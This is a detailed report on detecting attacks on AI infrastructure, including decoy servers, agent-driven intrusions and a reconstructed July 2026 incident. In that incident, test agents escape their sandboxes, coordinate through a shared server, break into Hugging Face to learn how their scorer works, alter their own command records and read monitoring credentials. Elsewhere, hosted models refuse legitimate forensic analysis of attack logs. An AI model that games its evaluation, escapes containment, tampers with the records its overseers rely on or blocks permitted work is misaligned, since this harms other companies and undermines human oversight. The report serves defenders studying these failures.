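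Pasquini and colleagues designed traps that don't depend on misleading the model. One fake server offers credentials for installing software, but a visitor must first name its model and write a short record explaining the change it wants to make. The researchers use the declared name if it is plausible and otherwise compare the writing with samples from known models. This method identified the right model about 90% of the time among 15 candidates. They also tried to identify the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and runs its commands. They delayed replies to see when the harness timed out and checked whether it masked passwords, which identified the right one of four harnesses in 92% of runs.

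When the researchers told agents to give a false name, the declared names became useless for identifying the model, but the agents' writing still helped. However, the researchers ran this test on their own agents. The comparison also always picks the nearest known model, so it would misidentify an attacker's model that isn't on the list. The method could be most useful for linking attacks on different victims.

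### What visitors do to decoy AI servers

Other decoys imitate the AI systems that attackers want to reach. Elzer and colleagues built one that imitates Ollama, a program that runs models on a user's own computers and asks for no password by default. They ran four copies of the decoy for 84 days, until 20 September 2026, and recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 internet addresses.

About 79% of the interactions only asked which models or software version the server had. Most prompts were simple sums or greetings, probably sent to check whether a model would answer. But some visitors tried to read credential files, install programs that mine cryptocurrency, or create an altered model under an official model's name. One altered model had instructions to ask its users for Bitcoin.

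The decoy had no real model, no training process to poison, and no other systems for an intruder to reach, so it couldn't show how an attacker would move through a company's network. Elzer and colleagues also saw nobody using it to attack third parties, perhaps because it had no model capable of doing so. Zenity's *Bring your own agent* reports that the security company's decoys did record this between March and May 2026, when three separate operators used its exposed AI servers to supply the model for their own hacking tools. A real company would have paid for the computing those tools used.

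Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes attackers who knew the software well. In one case, the master key for a program that routes requests to several AI providers wasn't in any file, so they took it from the running program's memory. Another attacker hid a cryptocurrency miner in a folder named like the settings folder of an AI coding assistant. Wiz also recorded agents running commands after apparent prompt injections, but it didn't capture the prompts and had to reconstruct a likely example.

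Wiz recommends an alert whenever an AI server starts a command shell, because this catches an intruder however they got in. The alert would suit the retailer, whose support agent has no reason to start a shell.

Large totals from public decoys can come from very few visitors. GreyNoise's *Threat actors actively targeting LLMs* counts 91,403 attack sessions on decoy Ollama servers between October 2025 and January 2026. Two internet addresses produced 80,469 of them, or 88%, in eleven days. GreyNoise judged that a professional attacker was using those two addresses to build a list of targets, but that security researchers were probably behind another campaign in the same total. Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports 35,000 sessions on Pillar Security's decoys in December and January. Adding the two totals would be misleading because the same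 scanners may have visited both sets of decoys.

### Two intrusions that Sysdig attributed to AI agents

In May 2026 the security company Sysdig recorded two intrusions and concluded that an AI agent did most of the work in both. Both began with a known flaw in marimo, a tool for writing and running code in a browser, on servers open to the internet. *AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) gives these times for the intrusion on 10 May.

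| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 18:23:44 | Intruder connects to the notebook | 0 |
| 18:24:14 | Starts searching for credentials | 30 seconds |
| 19:26:31 | First uses a stolen cloud credential | 62 min 47 s |
| 19:30:30 | Logs in to a server on the internal network | 66 min 46 s |
| 19:32:23 | Sends the last command to copy the database | 68 min 39 s |

Sysdig summarizes the attack as taking under an hour, but its own timeline adds up to nearly 69 minutes. The delay between the theft of the credentials and their first use matters most for an alarm. An alert when the notebook began reading credential files would have left an hour to cancel the stolen credentials, ample time for the engineer in Schwartau's example, who needs about nine minutes. An alert on the first use of a stolen credential would have left less than six minutes. A decoy credential wouldn't have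 helped much, since it raises an alert only when someone tries to use it.

The intruder also sent 12 requests to the cloud provider through 11 internet addresses in 22 seconds. An alarm that counts requests by credential could have detected all 12, while counting by address would have shown only one or two from each.

Clark gives four reasons for thinking that an AI agent was choosing the commands as it went:

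- It asked for database tables by name, although nothing on the server identified the application that used the database.
- A comment in Chinese, meaning "See what else we can do", appeared among commands arriving from six addresses.
- The commands separated and shortened their output in ways that suit a program with limited space to read it.
- Later commands used passwords and names found in the output of earlier ones.

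Clark concedes that well-made human scripts can show any one of the formatting habits, but finds the whole pattern conclusive. An agent does seem the most likely explanation, though the first reason is weak. The intruder had asked the database for a list of its tables eight seconds before copying one, so the name may have come from that list. A person could also have prepared some of the commands with a model's help, which would explain the comment and the formatting. Speed doesn't settle the matter, because commands arrived about every ten seconds, a pace that would have counted as a sign of a person in Palisade's test.

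The evidence from 29 May is stronger because Sysdig had planted a test. Clark (2026) reports in *Agentic threat actor hits the orchestration plane* that an error message contained an instruction a person would normally skip, and the intruder's software followed it by requesting the address it named. The software also repeated an instruction that would have been invisible on an ordinary screen. A simple program that requests every address it finds could have requested the one in the error message, but it is a less likely explanation for the rest of the intrusion, in which the software changed its approach after receiving the results of earlier attempts.

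This intruder broke out of the notebook's isolated environment, took control of the host computer and copied a store of secrets, including database passwords and a key for OpenAI's models. The techniques were well known, and Clark notes that detection methods for them already exist.

Neither post identifies who ran the agents or shows how much a person directed them. Sysdig sells detection tools, so it has a commercial interest in the threat, but it published enough of the recorded commands for others to check much of its reasoning. Clark's main advice is to detect what an intruder is trying to do, such as reading credentials or copying a database. An agent writes new commands for each target, so lists of known commands will catch fewer attacks.

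### Spotting customers who are copying a model

A distillation attack can consist entirely of valid requests from paying customers, so a provider has to detect it from patterns in the queries and links between accounts.

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) proposed an early method for detecting attempts to copy models such as image classifiers. It measures how far apart an account's queries are. The distances between ordinary queries tend to follow a bell curve, while those between the artificial queries used in the copying attacks of the time did not. The paper reported that PRADA caught every earlier attack with no false alarms. *D-ADD* (2025) found it unsuitable for detecting later methods such as KnockoffNets, which can query a model with ordinary pictures from an unrelated collection.

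PRADA also examines each account separately, so attackers can evade it by spreading their queries over many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese AI companies: MiniMax (over 13 million), Moonshot (over 3.4 million) and DeepSeek (over 150,000). That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a programmer using a coding agent could easily reach.

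Anthropic therefore looked for accounts that acted together. The DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods, sent identical traffic patterns and coordinated their timing. Across the campaigns, the prompts also suggested that the senders were collecting training data. Some asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, and others asked it to grade answers against a list of criteria. Anthropic traced accounts to particular companies through internet addresses and details attached to requests. Some of those details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Other companies that had seen the same activity confirmed some of Anthropic's findings.

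Two other American developers described similar copying that month. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers attempts to copy Google's Gemini models. TechInformed's *Google disrupts Gemini model extraction attempts* reports that one cluster of more than 100,000 prompts was meant to make Gemini reveal its reasoning. OpenAI told the US House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' answers, according to the law and policy site Just Security.

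All three companies described attacks on themselves by competitors or would-be competitors. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) calls Google's report a self-assessment and its use of the word "theft" somewhat loaded. Anthropic also uses its findings to argue for export controls it already supported. Its evidence about coordinated accounts is detailed, but outsiders can't check it without the underlying records. The company also gives no detection rate or false alarm rate for its classifiers.

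False alarms are a serious problem because heavy legitimate use can look like an attempt to copy a model. Anthropic's example of a suspicious prompt asks for careful data analysis and is harmless by itself. It becomes suspicious when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. But a large company might buy 500 accounts with one payment card and use software that sends the same template every hour. The accounts would then match in payment, wording and timing for one innocent reason. Businesses also use models to grade answers for their own purposes.

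If a provider has 10 million accounts, 24,000 of them used for copying, a detector that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 21,600 copying accounts and 99,760 honest ones. The provider should not close all the flagged accounts, but it might be reasonable to ask their holders to verify their identity.

Copiers are harder to detect when they hide among real customers. Anthropic describes a reseller that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests, so links between accounts would also implicate those customers. A copier who uses a stolen access token can also hide behind its owner's normal history. The strongest evidence is probably a detail that ties a request to a rival's staff, but a careful copier would remove it.

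### Why counts of incidents are not rates of attack

Several organisations collect reports of attacks on AI systems and other AI failures. These collections are useful for finding examples, but their contents vary widely. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) explains that three of the main ones, the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, draw on news coverage. They are unlikely to include attacks that companies keep quiet.

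*GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, released in 2026, has 7,725 entries and focuses on security. It combines those sources with databases of software flaws, company reports and academic papers. Every entry needs at least one link to a source and has a grade ("curated", "reviewed" or "auto") that shows how closely anyone has checked it. Software merges duplicates when their flaw numbers, source numbers or links match, or when their titles are similar.

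An "incident" in this collection need not have harmed anyone. According to its documentation, the dataset also includes newly disclosed software flaws, attacks demonstrated by researchers, findings from security tests, and one entry for each kind of test in a public scanner for language models. Users who want to know what criminals have done have to filter by category first. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* distinguishes attacks seen in the wild from safety failures, disclosed flaws and research demonstrations, and separately records whether anyone suffered real consequences.

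Errors in sorting can also distort the totals. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) tests a list of leading risks from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, against 7,714 incidents. Both researchers work on the list. Three language models sorted 6,639 of the incidents into 20 types of risk, and 2,394 were outside the subject, such as those involving biased hiring tools. When people checked the labels, 93% of those for prompt injection were right, but only 13% of those for weaknesses in the databases that models search. One of the two researchers reviewed 1,200 incidents and overruled the models on 553, and nobody else has checked those decisions.

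The experts ranked prompt injection first, but it came around twelfth by number of incidents. Lambros and Wilson suggest that companies defend against it actively, so fewer successful attacks become public. Victims may also not notice the attacks, or a database of software flaws may not record attacks that exploit no particular flaw. The count can't show which explanation is right. MIT's *Incident overview*, which uses a language model to sort reports from the AI Incident Database, warns that voluntary reporting inevitably biases the sample.

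An attack rate also needs a denominator, such as the number of AI agents in use. If reported hijackings of agents rose from 100 to 200 in a year while the number of agents tripled, each agent's risk of a reported hijacking would have fallen by a third. Reports could also double with no change in the number of hijackings if companies disclosed 10% of them instead of 5%.

Researchers know how many decoys they ran and for how long, so they can calculate the traffic per decoy per day. But this rate can vary widely between decoys. Elzer and colleagues ran four over the same 84 days, and they recorded from 244 to 1,859 interactions a day. The number of distinct internet addresses that visited each decoy varied less, from 717 to 1,423, which makes it a steadier measure, although one attacker can use many addresses.

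## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face: which alarms rang and who acted

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, and kept their access for more than two days. Staff and monitoring tools at both companies detected some of the agents' activity, and the first signs at OpenAI came more than six weeks before the break-in. The intrusion is one of the few cases that outsiders can follow almost alert by alert.

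Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and published a timeline on 27 July. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. On the same day, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, organisations that study risks from AI, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which reconstructs what the agents did and why. The researchers did not examine how OpenAI detected or handled the incident, so the evidence on this comes mostly from OpenAI.

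### The test and the break-in

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI meant each one to work alone in a sandbox with no internet access. It had turned off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, because it wanted to measure everything they could do. The agents reached the internet through flaws in a shared server that supplied them with software packages. They then found Hugging Face users' credentials that were already public, got into the company's servers by uploading malicious datasets, and spread using more credentials they found there. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, did some.

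Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions (Schneier on Security, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). Wijk and colleagues, who received over a thousand transcripts from OpenAI, think the agents' main aim was to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of starting to share information, the agents had worked out how to produce the string that counts as a pass. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer to check whether they had obtained the string in the intended way.

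According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's own scorer made no such check, so the agents gained nothing by breaking into another company. Some of the tasks may also have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attacking agents' actions, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. The busiest day was Saturday 11 July, with 7,677 actions, or about one every 11 seconds. The company reconstructed the actions from logs that its team retrieved from an outside server the agents had taken over, so these counts don't show what its detectors saw. The counts are also incomplete. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700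 of them joined the attack.

OpenAI found that its agents had run code on 41 production workers, the programs that process uploaded datasets. The agents also took full control of at least one machine and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models, and its published software still matched the expected fingerprints. The agents reached no customer content except test solutions in five datasets.

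### Four signals at OpenAI

The trouble began on 12 May, well before the July test, when an agent in a training run left a note on the package server asking other agents to upload a file it lacked. OpenAI had given these agents a shared credential for the server, so others found the note and began using the server as a message board. By 26 May, agents were also using the server to reach the internet.

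| Date | Signal | What staff did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The runs continued |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged agents probing the internal network | On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed the crash of the package server | Responders found that agents had administrator access, took the server offline and rebuilt it; testing resumed on 7 July |
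| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual use of the package server's cloud identity | Responders began stopping the test five and a half hours later |

People made the May observation, but it never became an alert. OpenAI admits that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board. Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* opens with the company's admission that early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

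Agents gained administrator access to the package server on the evening of 26 June. On 27 June the detection tool flagged a port sweep, meaning that something was checking machine after machine for open connections. The on-call staff correctly worked out that agents were using the server as a message board and as a way into the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that the staff decided to let the test continue. OpenAI's report gives no reason for that decision.

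One likely reason is that a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking. If ExploitGym runs often set off the network alarms, a port sweep during a run is weak evidence that anything has gone wrong. But where the activity happens should matter more than what it looks like, because the agent's task is to attack its target inside the sandbox, not the package server. An alert limited to attacks outside the sandbox would have had few innocent explanations, as does a violation of the furniture retailer's rule that a conversation may open only one customer's records.

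The agents kept their access to the server for another eight days. OpenAI found out on 5 July because the agents had sent the server so much traffic that it crashed. Responders then discovered an unauthorised account and software that let the agents run commands. They cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the route the agents had used to become administrators and reported the flaw to the server's maker. Rebuilding the server also wiped the message board, which the on-call staff had identified eight days earlier but nobody in charge knew about.

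Testing resumed on 7 July, and by 00:06 UTC on 8 July the agents were back on the internet through the package server. By that afternoon they had a new message board. The repair had closed particular holes but had not stopped hundreds of agents from looking for new ones. OpenAI's timeline lists no further alert until 19 July. A blocked connection from a sandbox would have made a good alert, and there was one on 9 July, when OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent's attempt to connect to the internet before the agent found a way round them.

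The next alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, six days after the agents had lost their access to Hugging Face. By then agents were attacking OpenAI's own network. Some of them ran on a different unreleased model and had found signing keys left behind by earlier agents. At 14:43 they read 956 stored secrets. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these included credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. An intruder with such credentials may be able to interfere with the tool. Responders began stopping the test at 17:37, three minutes after an agent had solved one of its challenges in the intended way.

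It is fair to conclude that no alert at OpenAI was about the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critical review on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI might never have noticed the attack if the agents had left its own systems alone. "Never" is probably too strong, because Hugging Face had a lead pointing to OpenAI.

### A weekend at Hugging Face

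At 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, one of Hugging Face's servers returned some of its own secrets to an agent. At 16:07 an agent ran its first command there. Hugging Face's tools detected signs of the intrusion. In its first disclosure, the company said that a language model sorts its security telemetry and that correlating several signals had revealed the attack.

The later timeline, as summarised in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), was less flattering. According to that summary, several layers of security produced signals, including the tools that watch running programs and the system that collects logs. But the alert's severity did not rise as it should have, and nobody had a single picture of the attack while it was under way. The two accounts fit together if the pipeline joined the signals late, or joined them but rated the result too low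 to page anyone. The company's remedy supports this reading, since it changed its alerting so that a serious signal "pages a responder in minutes, any day of the week".

The disclosure does not give the time of the alert. The company wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion earlier that week, which suggests Monday 13 July, or Sunday at the earliest. The agents' last recovered action was at 14:14 UTC on Monday, after the security team had cut network access. The agents therefore had about 57 hours from the first leaked secret and 46 from the first command. These times fit either a low-rated alert that waited over the weekend or one that fired on Sunday night.

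Paging staff earlier could have prevented much of the damage. The agents took full control of a machine at 19:53 on Saturday, nearly four hours after their first command. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one worker to having administrator access across several groups of servers. They didn't download the private source code until 00:50 on Monday, so even a page on Sunday afternoon could have prevented that. One stolen credential made them much faster because its account had far more access than it needed.

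Hugging Face argued that the number of actions hid the successful ones among thousands of failures. skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes this part of the company's account at length. The argument explains well why people struggled to reconstruct the attack, but it explains less convincingly why nobody was paged, because every failed attempt also gives a detector another chance. If the company's telemetry had covered all of Saturday's 7,677 actions and a detector had flagged only 1% of them, it would have raised about 77 alerts that day. The hard part is turning 77 minor alerts into one serious one. A simple rule that raises the severity whenever minor alerts from the same group of servers pile up would help.

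Lists of suspicious addresses would have been little use because the agents sent their commands and collected the results through ordinary public websites, including Hugging Face's own dataset pages. Blocking those sites outright would have stopped the company's normal business.

### How the companies found that they had the same intruder

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it knew that the attacker was an AI agent system but not which model powered it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether the intruder had accessed OpenAI's data. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still described the attacker only as an AI agent framework.

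OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials that day among files in an outside account the agents had used for storage, and they contacted Hugging Face so that it could revoke them. According to Willison (2026), who describes OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them after the attack. Hugging Face's own investigation had also found the same account and the hostname of OpenAI's package server.

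Some of the matches are stronger evidence than others. The agents had started with credentials exposed on the public web, where two unrelated intruders could both have found them. If the two matching credentials were of that kind, they proved little alone. It is much harder to explain by coincidence why the name of a server inside OpenAI appeared in another company's break-in.

OpenAI (2026) announced its agents' involvement on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure and eight days after the agents lost their access. People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that the two companies first discussed the hack on or around 20 July, after Hugging Face had contained it and someone had told the FBI. Republic World's *OpenAI Misses Week‑Long Breach as Rogue AI Agent Hacks Company Systems* carries the Reuters story and an OpenAI spokeswoman's statement that it contained several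 inaccuracies, which she did not identify. OpenAI's message of 17 July is consistent with the story if Reuters' sources meant the first discussion of OpenAI's role in the hack.

The delay mattered because the agents were still running. Hugging Face had shut them out but couldn't stop them at their source, and they spent the following week breaking further into OpenAI. If Hugging Face had found the hostname by 17 July and passed it on, that might have settled the question that day. Shared warning schemes try to make such exchanges routine, but a company that has just been broken into has reasons to keep these details to itself, especially when it doesn't know who is asking or why.

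### The hosted models that refused to help

Hugging Face had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events to find out which credentials to cancel and which machines to rebuild. Its staff first sent the logs to leading models over the internet, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests, which contained many real attack commands. According to noze, these were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable models, and they treated analyzing an attack the same as launching one.

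Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers. The company reported that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. An ordinary search of the logs had found only a quarter of the secrets the agents took. The model helped decode the agents' disguised traffic, so investigators could cancel credentials they would otherwise have missed. Running the model in-house also kept the attack data, including live credentials, inside the company.

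The filters failed because an attacker and a responder can send the same text, and a filter that sees only the text must treat them alike. Xiao's proof about prompt injection rests on the same reasoning. Hugging Face complained that its attacker wasn't bound by the filters' rules. It was right, though it couldn't have known that OpenAI had deliberately reduced its models' refusals for the test.

A provider can get round the problem by checking who the customer is. OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved security teams wider access to its models, but this only helps companies that apply before they need the access. Hugging Face advises companies to choose a capable model they can run on their own computers and to test it in advance, though it said it wasn't arguing against safety measures on hosted models. A small firm like the retailer couldn't easily run a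 model of that size, so an approved account, or a contract with a security company that has one, makes more sense.

### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI's main remedy is a system of monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, together with its actions. The company had used such monitors mostly on its own staff's coding agents, and is now extending them to training and testing. The paging rules are as follows:

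1. When a monitor surfaces something worrying, the system aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes.
2. The most severe alerts, such as an agent crossing a critical security boundary, page someone at any hour, and the person paged can end the experiment.
3. If the paged teams can't establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity.
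4. OpenAI is building a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers.

On 27 June, the on-call staff seem to have asked whether there was enough reason to stop the test. The new rule requires a conclusive answer, so they would need enough reason to let it continue. They knew that agents were misusing a shared server to get into the network, so the alert was plainly real and the rule should have led to a pause. The same failure could still happen if staff count "this is only our own test" as proof of a false alarm. OpenAI is also writing down which behaviours require escalation, including unauthorised contact between agents, and who may decide to stop a run.

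The rule would have saved hours on 19 July. With 30 minutes for notice and another 30 for a decision, the pause would have come at about 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the 956 secrets. The rule would also have been fast enough at Hugging Face on 11 July, where the agents took nearly four hours to get from their first command to full control of a machine, but a faster intruder could do a lot in the hour before a pause.

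The three tool alerts at OpenAI all came on a Saturday or Sunday, as did the start of the break-in at Hugging Face. The timing is a good argument for round-the-clock paging and for giving whoever is on call at the weekend the authority to stop a test, though it may be a coincidence, and OpenAI doesn't report being short of staff.

Frequent pauses would interrupt harmless work. Suppose OpenAI runs 20,000 agents in a week and none does anything serious. A monitor that wrongly flags 0.1% of them would raise 20 false alarms, and one that wrongly flags 1% would raise 200. But the July response also interrupted work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI shut down the computing service it used for training on 20 July. It also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks on its latest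 models intended for release. If a pause on 27 June would have lost one day of comparable work, the eventual pause lost 14 times as much, not counting Hugging Face's losses. On that assumption, pausing in June would have lost less work on average if the chance of serious trouble was above 1 in 14.

OpenAI is also adding tripwires (decoys, in this report's terms), sensors on individual machines, programs that regularly test whether the alarms work, and a tool for halting every run of a given test at once. Decoy credentials look promising against agents like these, which repeatedly tested the credentials they found. Network restrictions should help too, because a pause is only useful if the agents could not leave first.

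The disruption was still going on when The Next Web published *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, with OpenAI's postmortem still to come. The article quotes the safety lead, Mia Glaese, as saying that OpenAI was "very far from everything running back to normal".

### Would the new monitor have caught it?

OpenAI claims that its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, had it been running in July. There are good reasons to believe some monitor could have done this. The agents wrote openly about what they were doing, and one reasoned that its attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" before continuing. OpenAI also tested its auto-review system, in which a second model checks risky actions, on runs from the incident. In these preliminary experiments, the system would have flagged most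 of the dangerous actions in each run. OpenAI already used auto-review in its products in July, so this result depends less on hindsight than the claim about the current monitor.

The claim about the new monitor relies heavily on hindsight. OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring's recall (detection rate) on the kinds of behaviour that had occurred, so the monitor should be expected to detect that attack. OpenAI also gives no false alarm rate, which matters because a monitor that paged someone about every ExploitGym run would also have caught this one in plenty of time.

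The timing also limits what the page could have been about. If the breach began with the first leaked secret, a page more than a day earlier must have come before 04:38 UTC on 10 July, and the agents didn't find the 14 Hugging Face credentials they used until 09:41 that morning. So the page would have been about agents talking to one another, reaching the internet or breaking out of their sandboxes. OpenAI staff had learned of such behaviour in May and June, and the runs had continued both times. (Counting from the first command on a Hugging Face server instead moves the cutoff eleven and a half hours later, late enough to include the credentials.) An earlier page would have prevented the break-in only if the person who received it had acted differently, so the rule about pausing is at least as important as the monitor.

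A monitor also depends on an accurate record. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had altered the record of their own commands in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, always on a small scale and to fool the automatic scorer. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its monitors read. Both findings can be true if the monitors use a separate record. Other companies that run agents should keep a record that the agents can't access.

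A fairer test would run the monitor on old training runs that nobody used to improve it, including many harmless ones, and count misses and false alarms. The test should also include kinds of misconduct the investigators hadn't studied, because the next group of agents may not use a message board.

### Autonomy or bad decisions

Hugging Face called the intruder an autonomous system, and no person directed its individual steps. Many security specialists think the emphasis on autonomy is misplaced. *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (Horatau, 2026) calls the case a major failure of operational security. Web browser makers assume that hostile code will eventually escape a sandbox, so they add further barriers and monitoring. OpenAI put models trained to find weaknesses into sandboxes that all had access to one shared server with an internet connection. *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack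 prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency* (Shah, 2026) cites experts who also pointed to human error and a test environment that OpenAI had not fully isolated.

OpenAI turned off the safeguards, gave many agents the same credential, set tasks that may have had no solution, let the test continue in June and restarted it two days after finding that agents had taken over a server. Its training had also sometimes rewarded agents for getting round the limits of their environment, so the company's choices partly caused the agents' behaviour. Better decisions at several of these points would probably have prevented the break-in.

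OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier that needed a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents. That combination was not very rare inside OpenAI, given that the alerts of June and July gave the company two chances to break it and the agents rebuilt their message board within two days of the restart.

The agents' abilities mattered as well as OpenAI's decisions. Human testers in a badly designed laboratory would be very unlikely to have broken into another company to learn how their exam was marked. The agents also found new flaws as fast as OpenAI closed the old ones, and they pooled what they learned across hundreds of runs. The LessWrong review most harshly criticises the staff who saw agents communicating and did not pass it on, but it also faults OpenAI for treating the models' behaviour as an ordinary engineering problem.

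Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI in July to release complete records of the agents to independent researchers. Wijk and colleagues have since seen many of them. The on-call staff's reasoning on 27 June remains unexplained, and an account of it would probably be more useful than the agents' records to other companies that have an alarm and someone to answer it.

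## Other break-ins and attempts at AI companies in 2026

Commentators named October 2026 "Black October" because so many firms that serve AI developers reported attacks that month, according to Mint's *AI hacks are coming thick and fast and overwhelming the internet*. Most of these firms published far less about their attacks than OpenAI and Hugging Face did about the July intrusion, so the cases below can be compared on only a few basic facts, some of which are missing.

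Perplexity runs an AI search engine, and Fireworks AI runs openly available models for other companies. WorkOS, Northflank and Trigger.dev sell services to software developers. The intruder in the Anthropic case was Cathedral, a security startup looking for flaws to report.

| Target | What the attacker wanted | What gave the attack away | Time until someone noticed | Who heard, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
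| Perplexity | Credentials for running two leading AI models | The company's AI agent platform found the pattern in its logs | 5 to 9 days | Security staff on 2 November, two other victims on 4 November, the public on 2 December |
| Fireworks, first breach | Money | Not public | Not public (noticed on 6 October) | The public in October, with a fuller notice on 9 November |
| Fireworks, second breach | Not public | Suspicious activity, with no details | About a day after the break-in at its supplier | Notion on 2 November, a public notice on 9 November |
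| WorkOS | Nothing from WorkOS, since the agent was taking a test | An employee noticed unusual load | 5 days | The public by 6 November |
| Northflank | Probably customers' keys | An alert from the security company Wiz | Not public | Customers on 30 October, the day of the alert |
| Trigger.dev | Probably customers' keys | Not public | Not public | Affected customers by 1 November |
| Anthropic | Flaws to report for a reward | Anthropic's monitoring, then Cathedral's own report | Not public | Anthropic, from Cathedral |

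### Forty accounts and one attacker

The attempt to break into Perplexity began between 24 and 28 October, when someone created a few throwaway accounts and used them to look around. On 2 November an AI agent sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes. Help Net Security's *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (2026) reports two more bursts the next day, of about 9,300 and 12,700 requests. Perplexity Computer, the company's own agent platform, flagged the activity on 2 November, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026).

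An alarm that monitored each account separately would have registered much less traffic. The attacker used more than 40 accounts and about 290 proxies (machines that pass on traffic and hide its origin), and opened a new account whenever one reached its request limit. Split evenly, the 70,000 requests in the three bursts would come to about 1,750 per account and 240 per proxy. Counting requests by credential would have worked against the intruder that Sysdig recorded in May, but Perplexity's attacker changed accounts as well as addresses.

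Infobae's *Un programa de IA atacó a Perplexity durante dos semanas* (2026) reports that Perplexity's system therefore grouped the accounts by shared internet addresses, email domains and the outside servers that received the results of their probes. The receiving servers were probably the best link, because thousands of honest customers may use the same email provider but have no reason to send probes that report to the same unknown server. A new mailbox is also easier for an attacker to set up than a new server.

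Linking the accounts probably wasn't necessary to notice the big sweep. It peaked at over 200 requests a second and tried about 28,000 guessed addresses in the company's web interface, so a simple count of errors across the whole service should have jumped. The links mattered more for the activity before and after the sweep. A few quiet accounts from October look harmless until somebody connects them to the sweep. Blocking accounts one at a time would also have left the attacker free to open another.

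The attempt failed for reasons unrelated to the alarm. The agent tried to trick Perplexity's servers into fetching cloud credentials, guessed the names of files that might hold secrets and asked for other users' data. Amazon's logs recorded 3,681 failed file look-ups in 14 hours. Perplexity checks where a link leads at the moment its servers open it, and whether each account has permission to see the data it requests. It reports that these checks blocked every attempt. In Schwartau's terms, the protection lasted longer than the attack, so Perplexity would have been safe even with a slower alarm.

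On 4 November Perplexity traced the probes to a server that the attacker had left open, with more than 10,000 files on it. It found live campaigns against two other companies and warned them the same day. At one, the agent had found a working credential in the deleted history of a code repository and taken over a customer's workspace. At the other, it had installed a program that contacted the attacker about 1,000 times in 15 hours. Neither intrusion gave the agent the model access it was seeking.

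Perplexity also published the attacker's addresses and domains so that others could block them, but only on 2 December, four weeks after it found the server. The attacker rotated through 290 proxies and had probably replaced many of them by then. This account comes entirely from Perplexity and makes one of its products look good. However, the company admits that the agent may have exaggerated its successes at the other two companies in its notes, and that the server was probably part of a larger operation.

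### How a warning travelled from Fireworks to its customers

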